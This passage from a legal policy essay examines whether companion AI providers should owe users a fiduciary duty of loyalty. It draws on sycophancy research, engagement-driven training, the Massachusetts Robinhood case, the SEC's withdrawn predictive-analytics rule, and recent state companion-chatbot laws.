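Tappin applies this to a study of sycophancy in *Science*, which found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In its experiments, people who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise than people who used a non-sycophantic chatbot. But the humans in the 49% comparison were largely strangers on Reddit and advice columnists, and in one experiment the non-sycophantic chatbot had instructions to regard the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable. A user's sister might have taken his side as readily as the sycophantic chatbot did.

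This is a good objection to the claim that companion AI harms people overall, and a strong reason not to ban it, but it is a weaker objection to a duty of loyalty. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparison with two alternatives: a world without the companion, and a world in which the provider had designed it more responsibly. Loyalty concerns the second comparison. A man may be better off with a manipulative companion than with none, and still worse off than he would be with the version his provider rejected because it earned less.

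The second comparison is also easier to make. Nobody knows what millions of users would do without their companions, but a provider that runs A/B tests can compare two versions of its app, as long as it measures more than engagement.

### Lange's three kinds of metric

Lange distinguishes metrics by how they relate to the user's interests. Some measure whether the user benefits, for instance by becoming less lonely or sleeping better. Optimising for these creates no conflict, because loyalty requires it.

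Satisfaction ratings, such as a thumbs-up, are an imperfect guide to the user's interests. A provider that relies on them too heavily is at first only incompetent, which falls under the duty of care. It becomes disloyal if it learns that the ratings are misleading and doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement.

Judging a companion app by retention or revenue creates a conflict of interest, because it ties decisions about the user to the provider's own gain. Lange considers this a breach of loyalty even if no one is harmed.

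Training the GPT-4o update on thumbs-up ratings looks like a failure of care, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. If the *Times* is right that OpenAI overruled its own staff because users kept returning, that decision was much closer to disloyalty.

Chai's experiment is harder to classify. Whether a user asks for a different reply measures satisfaction, but Irvine and colleagues used it to increase retention, and it worked better than conversation length did. Whether the provider had a conflict of interest therefore depends on why it chose the metric and which results decided whether it released a new version, as well as on what the metric measures.

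### Removing the conflict

Under fiduciary law, a fiduciary with a conflict of interest must eliminate it, neutralise it if that is impossible, and otherwise stop the activity. To eliminate the conflict, a companion app provider would have to earn money in a way that does not depend on keeping people attached. Charging once for permanent access would come close, although the provider would still have running costs to cover.

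Most providers would have to try to neutralise retention's influence on the companion. Lange proposes separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design what affects users, and having independent reviewers check the training. Companies would also record why they made each decision and name the people accountable for it. If these measures fail, the provider would have to stop tuning the companion for retention, but could presumably keep the app open.

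Lange thinks neutralisation is harder here than in finance or medicine. An adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so a firm can abolish the commission and leave her knowledge intact (though some trading apps have made this separation less clear by building engagement into the product). A companion, however, may be trained to optimise the same measure that serves the provider's interest. In Chai's 2023 system, the reward model was a separate component, so the company could have switched it off and got the original chatbot back. If a provider instead uses such a model to retrain the chatbot, the preference for prolonging conversations spreads through the chatbot's parameters, and nobody can pick out the replies it affected. The resulting conversations may then become training data for the next version.

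The difficulty is real, but Lange may overstate it. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o within days. A provider can keep older versions, retrain without the retention signal and compare the results, which is expensive but well understood. It is harder to keep retention out of the decision about which version to release, because managers will want to know which one earns more. That is an ordinary conflict of interest, and organizations commonly manage such conflicts with independent review and written records.

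### An invented example

Suppose a provider charges $10 a month and randomly assigns 10,000 new subscribers to each of two versions of its companion. Version A forgets each conversation when it ends and says a plain goodbye. Version B remembers past conversations and answers every goodbye by saying it has one more thing to share.

After three months, 6,000 people still subscribe to version A and 6,600 to version B. The provider also asks everyone who took part whether the companion has crowded out sleep, work or friends, and counts those who say yes as dependent. That includes 300 people in the version A group and 500 in the version B group. The two groups are otherwise doing equally well. Version B brings in $6,000 more a month, so the provider releases it.

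Under a strict no-conflict rule, the provider is in breach if the extra $6,000 influenced its choice, and would be even if version B had made nobody dependent. A user could claim the provider's gain without proving any loss. But almost every improvement to a product makes people more likely to keep paying for it. Read literally, the rule would forbid a provider from improving its companion for that reason without its users' consent. Lange seems to want a narrower rule, because he also allows providers to consider commercial factors as long as they do not sacrifice users' interests to them.

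Under a rule against "significant" conflicts, like the one in North Carolina's bills, the result would depend on how far the provider's choice went against its users' interests. The provider would argue that 98% of the version B group were no worse off. Its users would reply that the provider knew dependence had risen by two thirds.

Testing a third version would help a court decide. Suppose version C combines version B's memory with version A's plain goodbye, and after three months it has 6,450 subscribers and 310 dependent users. Memory therefore accounts for most of version B's extra subscriptions and almost none of the extra dependence. Adding the hook at the end of conversations earns the provider only $1,500 a month more than version C and leaves 190 more people dependent. A court would struggle to call that conflict insignificant, since version C is an obvious alternative that keeps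 three quarters of the extra income.

A rule that requires material physical or financial harm, like the main test in the federal Data Care Act, would probably permit version B, because dependence is neither physical nor financial. Even if the statute counted dependence as harm, an individual user would struggle to prove that version B had caused hers. About 300 of the 500 dependent users in the version B group would have become dependent with version A anyway. On these figures alone, the chance that version B caused a given user's dependence is about 40%, and civil courts normally require more than 50%.

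| Rule | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict at all | Breach if retention influenced the choice | Breach on the same condition, unless users consented |
| No significant conflict | Probably a breach | No breach |
| No material physical or financial harm | Probably no breach | No breach |

The middle rule gives the most sensible results, but it depends on evidence that many providers would not have. This provider asked about dependence. A provider that measured only retention would have seen 600 extra subscribers and no sign of a problem. If the duty punished providers only for what they knew, it would also give them a reason not to ask. The duty of loyalty therefore needs to be paired with the investigative side of the duty of care, which would require a provider to check how its most successful changes affect people.

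### Advertising inside the conversation

Advertising inside the conversation creates a second conflict of interest, because advertisers pay to influence what the companion recommends. Suppose a man tells his companion that he cannot sleep, and two meditation apps would help him equally. If the companion recommends one because its maker paid, he is no worse off, but his provider has still sold influence over the advice he received.

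Figueroa wrote in 2026 that companion apps had not yet fully built advertising into their conversations, although OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. De Freitas and colleagues report that some companion apps, including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, showed advertisements elsewhere on the screen in 2025. Claypool writes that OpenAI, Snap and Meta have announced plans to use what people tell their chatbots for commercial purposes such as targeted advertising.

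Figueroa is concerned about advertising that sounds like affection. A user admits to feeling unattractive, and the companion offers sympathy and then, in the same tone, names a beauty product without disclosing that someone paid for the mention. Figueroa would ban undisclosed promotion in companion chats and argues that European law already provides a basis for doing so. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding a message's commercial purpose as misleading if it is likely to lead someone to buy something they otherwise would not have bought.

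Labeling the advertisement would remove the deception but not the conflict of interest. The user would know that the beauty company had paid, but not whether the companion had brought up her appearance to lead into the advertisement, or whether it would have suggested something free if nobody had paid. Jack Balkin's version of the duty permits targeted advertising, but he was writing about companies that place advertisements next to other people's posts. When the companion itself makes the recommendation, the advertiser is also paying for the trust it has built with the user.

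This conflict is much easier to eliminate than the one over retention. The payment is separate from the reply, so a provider can refuse to sell recommendations and keep advertisements visibly outside the chat. Because the provider can eliminate the conflict, the fiduciary order requires it to do so.

### What loyalty would bar, permit and leave open

Even a minimal duty of loyalty would bar a provider from designing a companion to delay users who say goodbye. This applies to messages that provoke curiosity as well as those that appeal to guilt or describe grabbing the user's arm, because the provider gains from the delay in each case. The duty would also bar the blurred selfie that Boine received, messages saying the companion misses the user that are meant to draw lonely people back, and paid recommendations in the companion's own voice. If a provider discovered that a feature increased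 renewals largely by making users dependent, it could not keep that feature.

A duty of loyalty permits much ordinary product design. A provider may make replies faster, write better characters and give the companion a memory that users can turn off, even if it expects these changes to increase renewals. It may charge an openly stated price, use retention figures to plan its finances and send reminders that users have asked for. A companion may express sadness when a user leaves if that is part of a story the user chose, and a pirate captain in a fantasy game may even grab a sailor's arm.

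Whether providers should use retention as a training target is disputed. Lange would have them stop unless they can keep it from shaping how the companion treats people. A more permissive rule would allow it if the provider also measured dependence and wellbeing and could show that neither got worse. Chai's results give this rule some support, since much of what improved retention there may have been harmless. But the rule would depend heavily on the provider's own tests, and the evidence from Character.AI users suggests that the average effects may be too small for most providers to detect.

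Loyalty is even harder to apply to warmth. It can forbid the provider to make a companion more affectionate when a user tries to cancel, but it offers much less guidance on how affectionate the companion should be on an ordinary evening, when the user has asked for company and has nowhere else to be.

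## Robinhood and the use of a fiduciary rule against engagement design

The closest precedent for using a fiduciary rule against engagement optimisation comes from finance. In December 2020 Massachusetts charged Robinhood, a trading app popular with young investors, with breaching a fiduciary duty to its customers, partly because its game-like features encouraged them to trade more. The state's highest court later upheld the rule imposing that duty, and Robinhood dropped many of the features. But the case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the features had breached the duty.

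### A fiduciary rule for brokers

American law has long distinguished investment advisers from brokers. Advisers, who usually manage clients' money continuously for a fee, owe them fiduciary duties. Brokers mainly carry out trades that customers choose. When brokers recommended an investment, they traditionally needed only reasonable grounds to think it suitable. In 2019 the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told brokers to act in customers' "best interest" but did not hold them to the same standard as advisers.

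William Galvin, who regulates securities in Massachusetts as Secretary of the Commonwealth, thought this too weak. His office adopted its own fiduciary rule for brokers on 6 March 2020 and began enforcing it on 1 September. The rule's duty of loyalty requires a broker to disclose material conflicts of interest and to make all reasonably practicable efforts to avoid conflicts, eliminate those it cannot avoid, and mitigate any that remain. The broker must also give advice without regard to anyone's interests except the customer's.

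This is thick loyalty, worded much like New York's failed privacy bill. But it applies only when the broker gives investment advice or makes a recommendation, which is just part of what a broker does.

### The complaint against Robinhood

The case was the first to enforce the new rule, according to the Secretary of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Galvin Charges Robinhood Over Gamification and Options Trading* (2020). The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Administrative Complaint*, dated 16 December 2020, says that Robinhood wanted customers to trade often because it earned more when they did. It charged customers no commission. Instead, the firms that executed their trades paid Robinhood for sending them the orders, an arrangement called payment for order flow.

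According to the complaint, confetti fell on the screen whenever a customer made a trade. Customers waiting for a new cash management feature could move up the queue by tapping a picture of a debit card up to 1,000 times a day, and they slipped back if they missed a day. Robinhood attracted new customers with free shares, naming Microsoft, Visa and Apple, although few people would receive those. It also sent notifications with emojis to customers who had not yet traded. One contained the phrase "choosing stocks is hard" and linked to a list of the shares whose prices were changing most.

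Robinhood had 486,598 accounts in Massachusetts, together worth about $1.67 billion. According to the complaint, at least 670 customers with little or no investment experience averaged five or more trades a day. One customer with no experience made 12,748 trades, about 92 a day.

The complaint also alleged that Robinhood had as many as 70 outages and disruptions in eleven months, and that it approved at least 680 Massachusetts customers for options trading who did not meet its own criteria. The outages were failures of care, since Robinhood gained nothing when its app crashed. The disloyalty accusation was that Robinhood had put revenue ahead of its customers by encouraging them to trade constantly.

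These figures do not show that the features caused the trading, because the complaint includes no comparison with customers who did not see the features. According to the later settlement, the confetti followed only a customer's first trade. If so, it can hardly explain the other 12,747 trades. The timing is also a problem for the state, because most or all of the trades came before it began enforcing the rule. According to the complaint, this customer made them in just over six months, starting on 1 February 2020.

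### Whether the app gave advice

Under a strict duty of loyalty, the state did not have to prove that confetti made anyone trade. But it did have to show that Robinhood gave advice or made recommendations. Robinhood denied doing either and called itself a "self-directed" broker whose customers made their own choices.

The complaint compares Robinhood, which showed customers lists of popular shares, to a broker who hands a customer a list and then pretends to be surprised when the customer buys from it. The comparison is persuasive for the lists and for the notifications that linked to them. It is less persuasive for the confetti and the card tapping, which most resembled engagement optimisation. Those features did not favour any particular investment, so they were the hardest to bring under the rule.

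A companion provider could make the same defence by saying that it sells companionship rather than advice. When the retired teacher's companion tells her it has been waiting for her all day, it isn't recommending anything. So a duty of loyalty for companion AI would have to cover how the provider designs the conversation, as North Carolina's bills and the Virginia committee's text do.

### Why the court upheld the rule

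Robinhood sued in April 2021 to have the rule struck down, and a lower court agreed that Galvin had exceeded his authority. The Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, reversed that decision on 25 August 2023. Justice Wendlandt's opinion in *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth & another* (2023) left open whether Robinhood gave advice, because the appeal concerned only the rule's validity.

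The rule rests on a state law that prohibits "unethical or dishonest conduct or practices" in the securities business and lets the Secretary define its terms. Robinhood argued that the phrase referred to the industry's existing norms, which had never made brokers full fiduciaries. Wendlandt replied that the industry had abandoned those norms. Brokers had begun to give more advice and call their staff advisers, and studies showed that customers could no longer tell brokers from investment advisers.

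Robinhood also relied on *Patsos v. First Albany* (2001), in which the same court had held that brokers owe general fiduciary duties only if they make most of their customers' investment decisions. Robinhood would almost certainly not have been a fiduciary under that test. Wendlandt held that a regulation could give customers more protection without displacing the older rule. A legislature could likewise protect users of companion AI even if no court would call their relationship with the provider fiduciary.

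The court also rejected an argument based on federal law, treating the SEC's standard as a minimum that states could exceed. It rejected the claim that the rule was too vague to follow because investment advisers already understood the obligations it imposed on brokers. A companion provider would have a better vagueness argument, since it has no comparable profession to look to for guidance.

The opinion may also give states a way to act without a new statute. Wendlandt compared the Secretary's power with that of the Massachusetts attorney general, who may define "unfair or deceptive" business practices, including ones that nobody foresaw when the law passed. An attorney general could try to use that power to write a loyalty rule for companion providers. But the court gave weight to Galvin's extensive record of investor confusion and harm, and the evidence on companion AI is thinner. A rule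 about what a companion says would also face free speech objections that the court did not have to consider.

A state can regulate companies based elsewhere. Brumme (2024) notes in *SJC Holds Broker-Dealers Serving Massachusetts Customers to a Fiduciary Standard* that the Massachusetts rule covers out-of-state brokers who make online recommendations to customers in Massachusetts.

### What the settlement cost and changed

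Robinhood settled in January 2024 for $7.5 million. Under the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024), the fine also resolved an investigation into a 2021 data breach that exposed contact details of about 117,000 people in the state. The whole fine came to only about $15 for each Massachusetts account Robinhood had when the state filed its complaint. The state had asked for compensation for customers and disgorgement of Robinhood's profits, but the order includes neither.

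Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the allegations about its features. The order lists two violations, failing to observe "high standards of commercial honor" and failing to supervise properly. Neither is a breach of the fiduciary rule. Robinhood pointed this out in a statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges*, and added that the order did not find that its engagement practices had negatively influenced customers.

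The order did more to change the app, although Robinhood had already dropped several features.

| Feature | When Robinhood dropped it | What the order requires for Massachusetts customers |
|---|---|---|
| Confetti | By 31 March 2021 | No confetti or other celebratory images tied to how often people trade |
| Digital scratch-off ticket for free shares | By 5 April 2021 | No features that mimic games of chance |
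| Notifications linking to lists of shares | By January 2022 | No general notifications that promote particular lists |
| Tapping to move up a queue | After the complaint; no date given | No similar feature |
| Lists of popular shares | Kept | A notice that the list reflects Robinhood's own data |

Robinhood dropped the confetti less than four months after the complaint and more than two years before the state's highest court upheld the rule. The complaint may not have been the only reason, because Congress also held hearings on Robinhood in 2021 after a frenzy of trading in GameStop shares.

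The order also made Robinhood hire an independent consultant to confirm the changes and review how it used lists and engagement features with inexperienced customers. Robinhood had to adopt the consultant's recommendations if the state found them acceptable. Companion AI needs this kind of review even more, because a companion trained to prolong conversations may have no single feature that a regulator could ban and easily check from outside, as it could with confetti.

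### The SEC's proposal on predictive analytics

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have dealt with engagement optimisation more directly. Its chair, Gary Gensler, warned in the announcement that firms might optimise their models to put their own interests ahead of investors' (SEC, 2023).

The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) defines "covered technology" as any algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investment-related behaviour or outcomes. The definition includes machine learning, but also a spreadsheet that uses past market returns to recommend how to divide someone's savings. It excludes both a web page that only shows an account balance and a chatbot that resets passwords.

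The rule would have applied whenever a firm used such technology to engage or communicate with investors, whether or not it recommended anything. The SEC specifically mentioned game-like prompts, so Robinhood could not have escaped by calling itself self-directed. Firms would have had to take three steps:

1. Test the technology before using it, and periodically afterwards, to see whether it took the firm's own interests into account. If it did, the firm had a conflict of interest.
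2. Decide whether the conflict put the firm's interests ahead of investors'.
3. If so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

Firms could not have relied on disclosure alone, or on good intentions as a defence. In one of the SEC's examples, an algorithm uses current costs for a firm's own products but outdated, higher costs for identical products from its rivals, so it favours the firm even though nobody planned this. A companion AI can likewise come to exploit loneliness without anyone planning it.

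The SEC's three steps would suit companion AI well because they separate having a conflict of interest from acting on it at someone else's expense. Under these steps, the hypothetical provider that tested a memory feature and a "one more thing" reply to goodbyes would have had to examine both, but it could probably have kept the memory feature.

The proposal would also have made firms keep a list of their covered technologies, the results of their tests and the reasons for their decisions. Similar records would show why a companion provider chose one version over another.

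### Objections and withdrawal

When the SEC asked about digital engagement practices in 2021, Robinhood opposed new rules, arguing that investors can deal with conflicts of interest if firms disclose them adequately. Trade associations for brokers and investment advisers also opposed new rules. The SEC rejected their position in its 2023 proposal, which would have required firms to do more than disclose conflicts.

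The proposal's breadth was another problem. ICI, which represents investment funds, called it broad and noted that the commissioners had approved it 3 to 2 along party lines. Commissioner Mark Uyeda (2023), who voted against it, complained that the SEC seemed to treat even a vague request for comment as adequate notice of what a final rule might contain.

The objection that the proposal was too broad is a good one. Firms would have had to eliminate only the conflicts that put their own interests first, but to find them they would have had to test and document every covered tool, including spreadsheets. A rule for companion AI could be narrower, applying only when a provider trains, tests or configures a companion using time spent, messages sent, return visits or renewals.

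The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so nobody knows whether firms could have followed it at a reasonable cost.

### Automated investment advisers

Robo-advisers, which give investment advice through software, are investment advisers and so already owe their clients fiduciary duties. Federal law is more lenient than the Massachusetts rule because it lets advisers address many conflicts of interest through full and fair disclosure.

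The SEC's 2022 case against Charles Schwab shows how a conflict of interest can be built into an automated service. Schwab advertised robo-adviser portfolios with no advisory fee and said it used a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". According to the SEC, it had set the share of each portfolio held in cash at levels that guaranteed revenue for an affiliated company. Extra cash could reduce clients' returns when markets rose. The case, which Schwab settled, was mainly about its failure to disclose this.

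Automated advisers therefore show that a company can owe fiduciary duties for what its software does, even if no employee deals with the client. But their clients come for financial advice, so the company's undertaking is much clearer than it is with companion AI.

### What finance has and companion AI lacks

Robinhood had to register as a broker to do business in Massachusetts, and the state could suspend or revoke its registration. Companion providers generally need no licence, and there is no licensing body for companionship. North Carolina's bills, however, would license some health chatbots.

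Financial regulators also have examiners, who can find problems before a customer complains. The SEC's staff reported in 2021 that nearly all the automated advisers they had examined received a deficiency letter. Examiners can use records that firms must keep. Massachusetts could count each Robinhood customer's trades and compare them with the customer's reported investing experience. A regulator investigating a companion provider might find years of chats but no record of whether users had become lonelier.

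Money is also easier to measure than loneliness. A regulator can add up a customer's losses, although the complaint against Robinhood relied on how often its frequent traders traded rather than on their total losses. Frequency works as evidence in finance because 92 trades a day is extraordinary for someone with no investment experience, whereas 92 messages to a companion might be an ordinary evening's conversation. Psychologists have questionnaires for loneliness and dependence, but there is no agreed way to weigh the immediate comfort a user gets from a companion against the risk that she may stop seeing friends.

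Brokers also ask customers about their goals and how much risk they will accept, which lets a regulator compare their trading with their answers. A companion provider could ask new users what they want from the companion and how much time they want to spend with it. If a user who had asked for half an hour a day was soon spending four hours, the provider would have a reason to check whether its design was the cause. But she might have changed her mind, and a provider that profits from the extra hours should not be the only one to decide whether she has.

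## State laws that restrict chatbot features without a loyalty duty

While the loyalty bills in North Carolina and Virginia stalled, other states passed laws on what providers' chatbots must and must not do. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with such laws as of 1 September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. California and New York have each since passed a second, stricter law to protect children.

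### What the twelve laws require

All twelve laws make providers disclose that a chatbot is not human. Washington requires the notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours, or every hour for minors. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), a chart for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, California and Oregon require it only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human. An app that openly calls itself an AI companion may therefore never have to show an adult the notice in those states. The retired teacher, whose companion says it has been waiting for her all day, would gain little from the notice. She already knows she is talking to software, and the notice wouldn't tell her that her provider chose the line to increase renewals.

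All twelve also require providers to detect suicidal users and refer them to crisis services. Oregon's law adds that if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, the provider must use clinical best practices to decide what else to do.

Ten of the laws, all but New York's and Rhode Island's, give minors extra protection. The protections listed by Tobey and colleagues are blocks on sexual content, parental controls, and reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and designs that maximise engagement. How many minors these protections cover depends on what a provider must know about its users' ages. California's 2025 law protected only users the provider knew were minors, so a provider that never asked had fewer duties. Oregon's law also covers users the provider has reason to believe are minors, and Colorado makes providers estimate ages. Connecticut regulates the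 product itself more strictly, forbidding providers to offer minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, whatever precautions the provider has taken.

Few bills would restrict engagement for adults. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker last updated in May 2026, lists more than 80 state bills and describes three as protecting users of every age. Of these, only Virginia's SB 796 deals with emotional dependence. The tracker is about children, so it may omit some bills that protect adults.

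### Techniques, purposes and outcomes

A rule on engagement can bar a technique (what the chatbot does), a purpose (why the provider made it do that) or an outcome (what happens to the user). An inspector can often find a banned technique in a transcript. Proving an outcome requires evidence about users' lives. A duty of loyalty is mainly a rule about purposes, and proving a purpose usually requires the provider's internal records.

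An early draft of SB 243, California's first companion law, would have required providers to take reasonable steps to stop companions from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", whatever the user's age. LegiPlex reproduces that draft. The final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has no rule on engagement, but it kept the notices, the crisis protocol and a break reminder every three hours for known minors.

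The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) contains two restrictions that protect only minors. Providers must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from giving rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" users spend with it. They must also stop it from responding to a goodbye with unsolicited distress or loneliness, or with other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy. The second restriction does not depend on the provider's purpose, so it would cover the pleading farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested even if the provider never intended them, but it would not cover the more effective "one more thing" message, which relies on curiosity.

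Oregon's definition of a companion is also narrow. It covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, keep up a personal dialogue and ask unprompted emotional questions, so a provider might avoid the law by removing the questions.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) is broader. It requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which it describes as causing the chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. This describes an outcome, though one of a longer relationship rather than an injury. Some of the bill's eight examples are defined by the technique alone, such as prompting a user to return for companionship or imitating a romance. Others depend on purpose, such as excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". The word "including" before the examples suggests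 that a court could recognise others.

Because the retired teacher is an adult, the engagement rules in Washington's law do not protect her. If she were fifteen and her provider knew it, the line about waiting all day would probably violate the law.

New York's new law almost entirely restricts specific chatbot techniques. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. Among other things, a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it has human emotions, imply a personal relationship, flatter the user or present outputs as its own opinions. Only one clause mentions engagement, and it applies only when outputs that optimise engagement also "supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails. The clause therefore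 restrains providers with weak guardrails less, because they have less to supersede.

The law covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as dedicated companions. It also affects adults, because a provider must withhold the twelve features from anyone whose age it has not checked by an approved method. The teacher would get the restricted version until she proved her age. Once she did, the law would no longer limit what her companion said to keep her subscribed.

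A ban on a technique can also stop a provider from using it for the user's benefit. New York bars a chatbot from using what a minor told it about their health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. A loyal provider would want its chatbot to warn her, but the law may forbid the chatbot to use the earlier conversation to do so.

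Gluck told Levy that several of the categories are unclear about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law applies to outputs "at any point" in an interaction, so a single compliment might be a violation. A state may find it easier to defend such a list against a free speech challenge when the list protects children, but after *Chiles v. Salazar* a ban on voicing opinions looks vulnerable.

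The law's remedies are stronger than its engagement clause. Only the attorney general can sue, but she can seek up to $25,000 per violation and disgorgement of the provider's profits. Disgorgement is one of the main fiduciary remedies, and New York can seek it without having to show that the provider is a fiduciary.

### The final version of California's SB 1119

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) reports that it was one of 13 children's online safety bills he signed that day. SB 1119 is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027.

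Providers that admit children will have to take reasonable measures against fourteen chatbot behaviours. These include discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, simulating romantic interest, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. The law also bars advertising based on personal information from a child's chats, but it allows age-appropriate advertisements related to goods or services that the child mentions an interest in during the current session.

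The default settings may do more to limit engagement than the list. They turn off push notifications and the companion's memory of earlier conversations, and they limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. The time limits work against any technique for prolonging conversations, including ones not yet invented. Only a parent can change these settings.

An adult gets these protections only if the provider decides not to check ages, because it must then treat everyone as a child.

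An earlier draft came closer to a duty of loyalty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes the draft's ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies, which it defined as validating users "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The final law bars praise that is "disproportionate to the context". Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove why a chatbot flatters children, but a provider may tune a chatbot's warmth to maximise retention as long as each compliment seems proportionate.

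SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. The deletion has no delayed start, so it apparently takes effect on 1 January 2027, leaving children without the break reminders for the six months before the new duties begin. An injured user could claim at least $1,000 per violation under SB 243, but under SB 1119 a child must prove actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

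| Law | What it says about engagement | Kind of rule | Does that rule cover adults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Nothing | None | No rule to apply |
| Oregon SB 1546 | No rewards meant to maximise time; no guilt or distress at goodbyes | Purpose, then technique | No |
| Washington HB 2225 | No manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship | Outcome, with techniques and purposes as examples | No |
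| California SB 1119 | Fourteen barred behaviours, time limits, and memory and notifications off | Mainly techniques | Only if the provider does not check ages |
| New York S9051B | Twelve barred features, one of them about engagement | Mainly techniques | Only until the provider has checked their age |

### What companies asked for

Much of the lobbying was about which products the laws should cover. All the laws that Tobey and colleagues count, except Hawaii's, exempt chatbots used for business purposes or other narrow functions. Washington also exempts narrow educational tools, but only if they don't offer open-ended companionship. That condition matters because a homework helper that will also talk for hours about a break-up is a companion for a pupil who uses it that way.

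Companies wanted wider exemptions in New York. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked legislators to set the bill aside. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that students from poorer families, who use AI in place of private tutors, would lose most if providers withdrew or restricted their tools. Brinsa reports a similar complaint from Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta. The final law exempts research and technical tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, so it covers most general assistants.

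In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from companions foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour, much as Connecticut's law now does. Early in 2026, before supporting or opposing any California bill, OpenAI proposed a ballot measure with AB 1064's sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media. They dropped it after child safety groups and others objected to its contents and to bypassing the legislature. OpenAI later supported SB 1119, which built on the abandoned measure.

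Other companies wanted SB 1119 weakened. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's obligations too prescriptive, TechNet objected to its overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said it would cost startups too much. After the July hearing, legislators replaced annual audits with audits every two years, dropped punitive damages and removed researchers' access to audit data. They also deleted the overlapping parts of SB 243. These changes went the way the industry wanted, though the timing doesn't prove that lobbying caused them.

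The final law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. That threshold is about four times what Appfigures expected all dedicated companion products to earn in 2025, so the audits will cover OpenAI and Meta but hardly any company that sells only companions.

### Care, product liability and family law

Legislators who want something broader than a list of restrictions could impose an open-ended duty of care instead of a duty of loyalty. This would require providers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. SB 1119 contains a limited version for children. Providers must assess the risk of certain harms, including severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm, and reasonably mitigate that risk.

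A duty of care covers carelessness that doesn't benefit the provider. If a companion encourages a girl to skip meals because nobody tested it on that subject, the provider was incompetent, not disloyal. But a provider can meet that duty and still put its own interests ahead of the user's in smaller matters. For example, the retired teacher has given up her choir, which no court would call severe harm.

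Winters and colleagues' model bill uses product liability law, under which an injured user could recover for a defective design without proving what anyone at the company intended. This would help a family after a suicide more than a loyalty claim would, because the family might not be able to show that a conflict of interest influenced the chatbot's replies. Product liability does little for users who have lost only time or money, or whose injuries are hard to trace to one feature.

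Clare Huntington's family law approach, which focuses on whether users can detach, covers a possessive persona even if the provider earns nothing from it. It would not cover a companion that is kind and easy to leave but recommends a particular meditation app because its provider is paid to promote it. A duty of loyalty covers that paid recommendation but does not easily cover the possessive persona unless the provider gains from the possessiveness.

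These standards are compatible, so a state could adopt both a duty of care for serious harm and a duty of loyalty for conflicts of interest. The lists of restrictions that states have already enacted would then serve as specific rules under a general one, like Richards and Hartzog's subsidiary duties.

### Federal bills and rules abroad

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three in Congress before the autumn signings. Senate committees had approved Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act and Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act, and the House had passed the KIDS Act. In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

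Congress could also override the state laws, but has so far been reluctant to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and his executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge their laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and this one makes an exception for child safety. The California, Washington and New York laws have clauses that preserve the rest of the law if a court strikes down part of it. Gluck notes that Oregon's law has no such clause.

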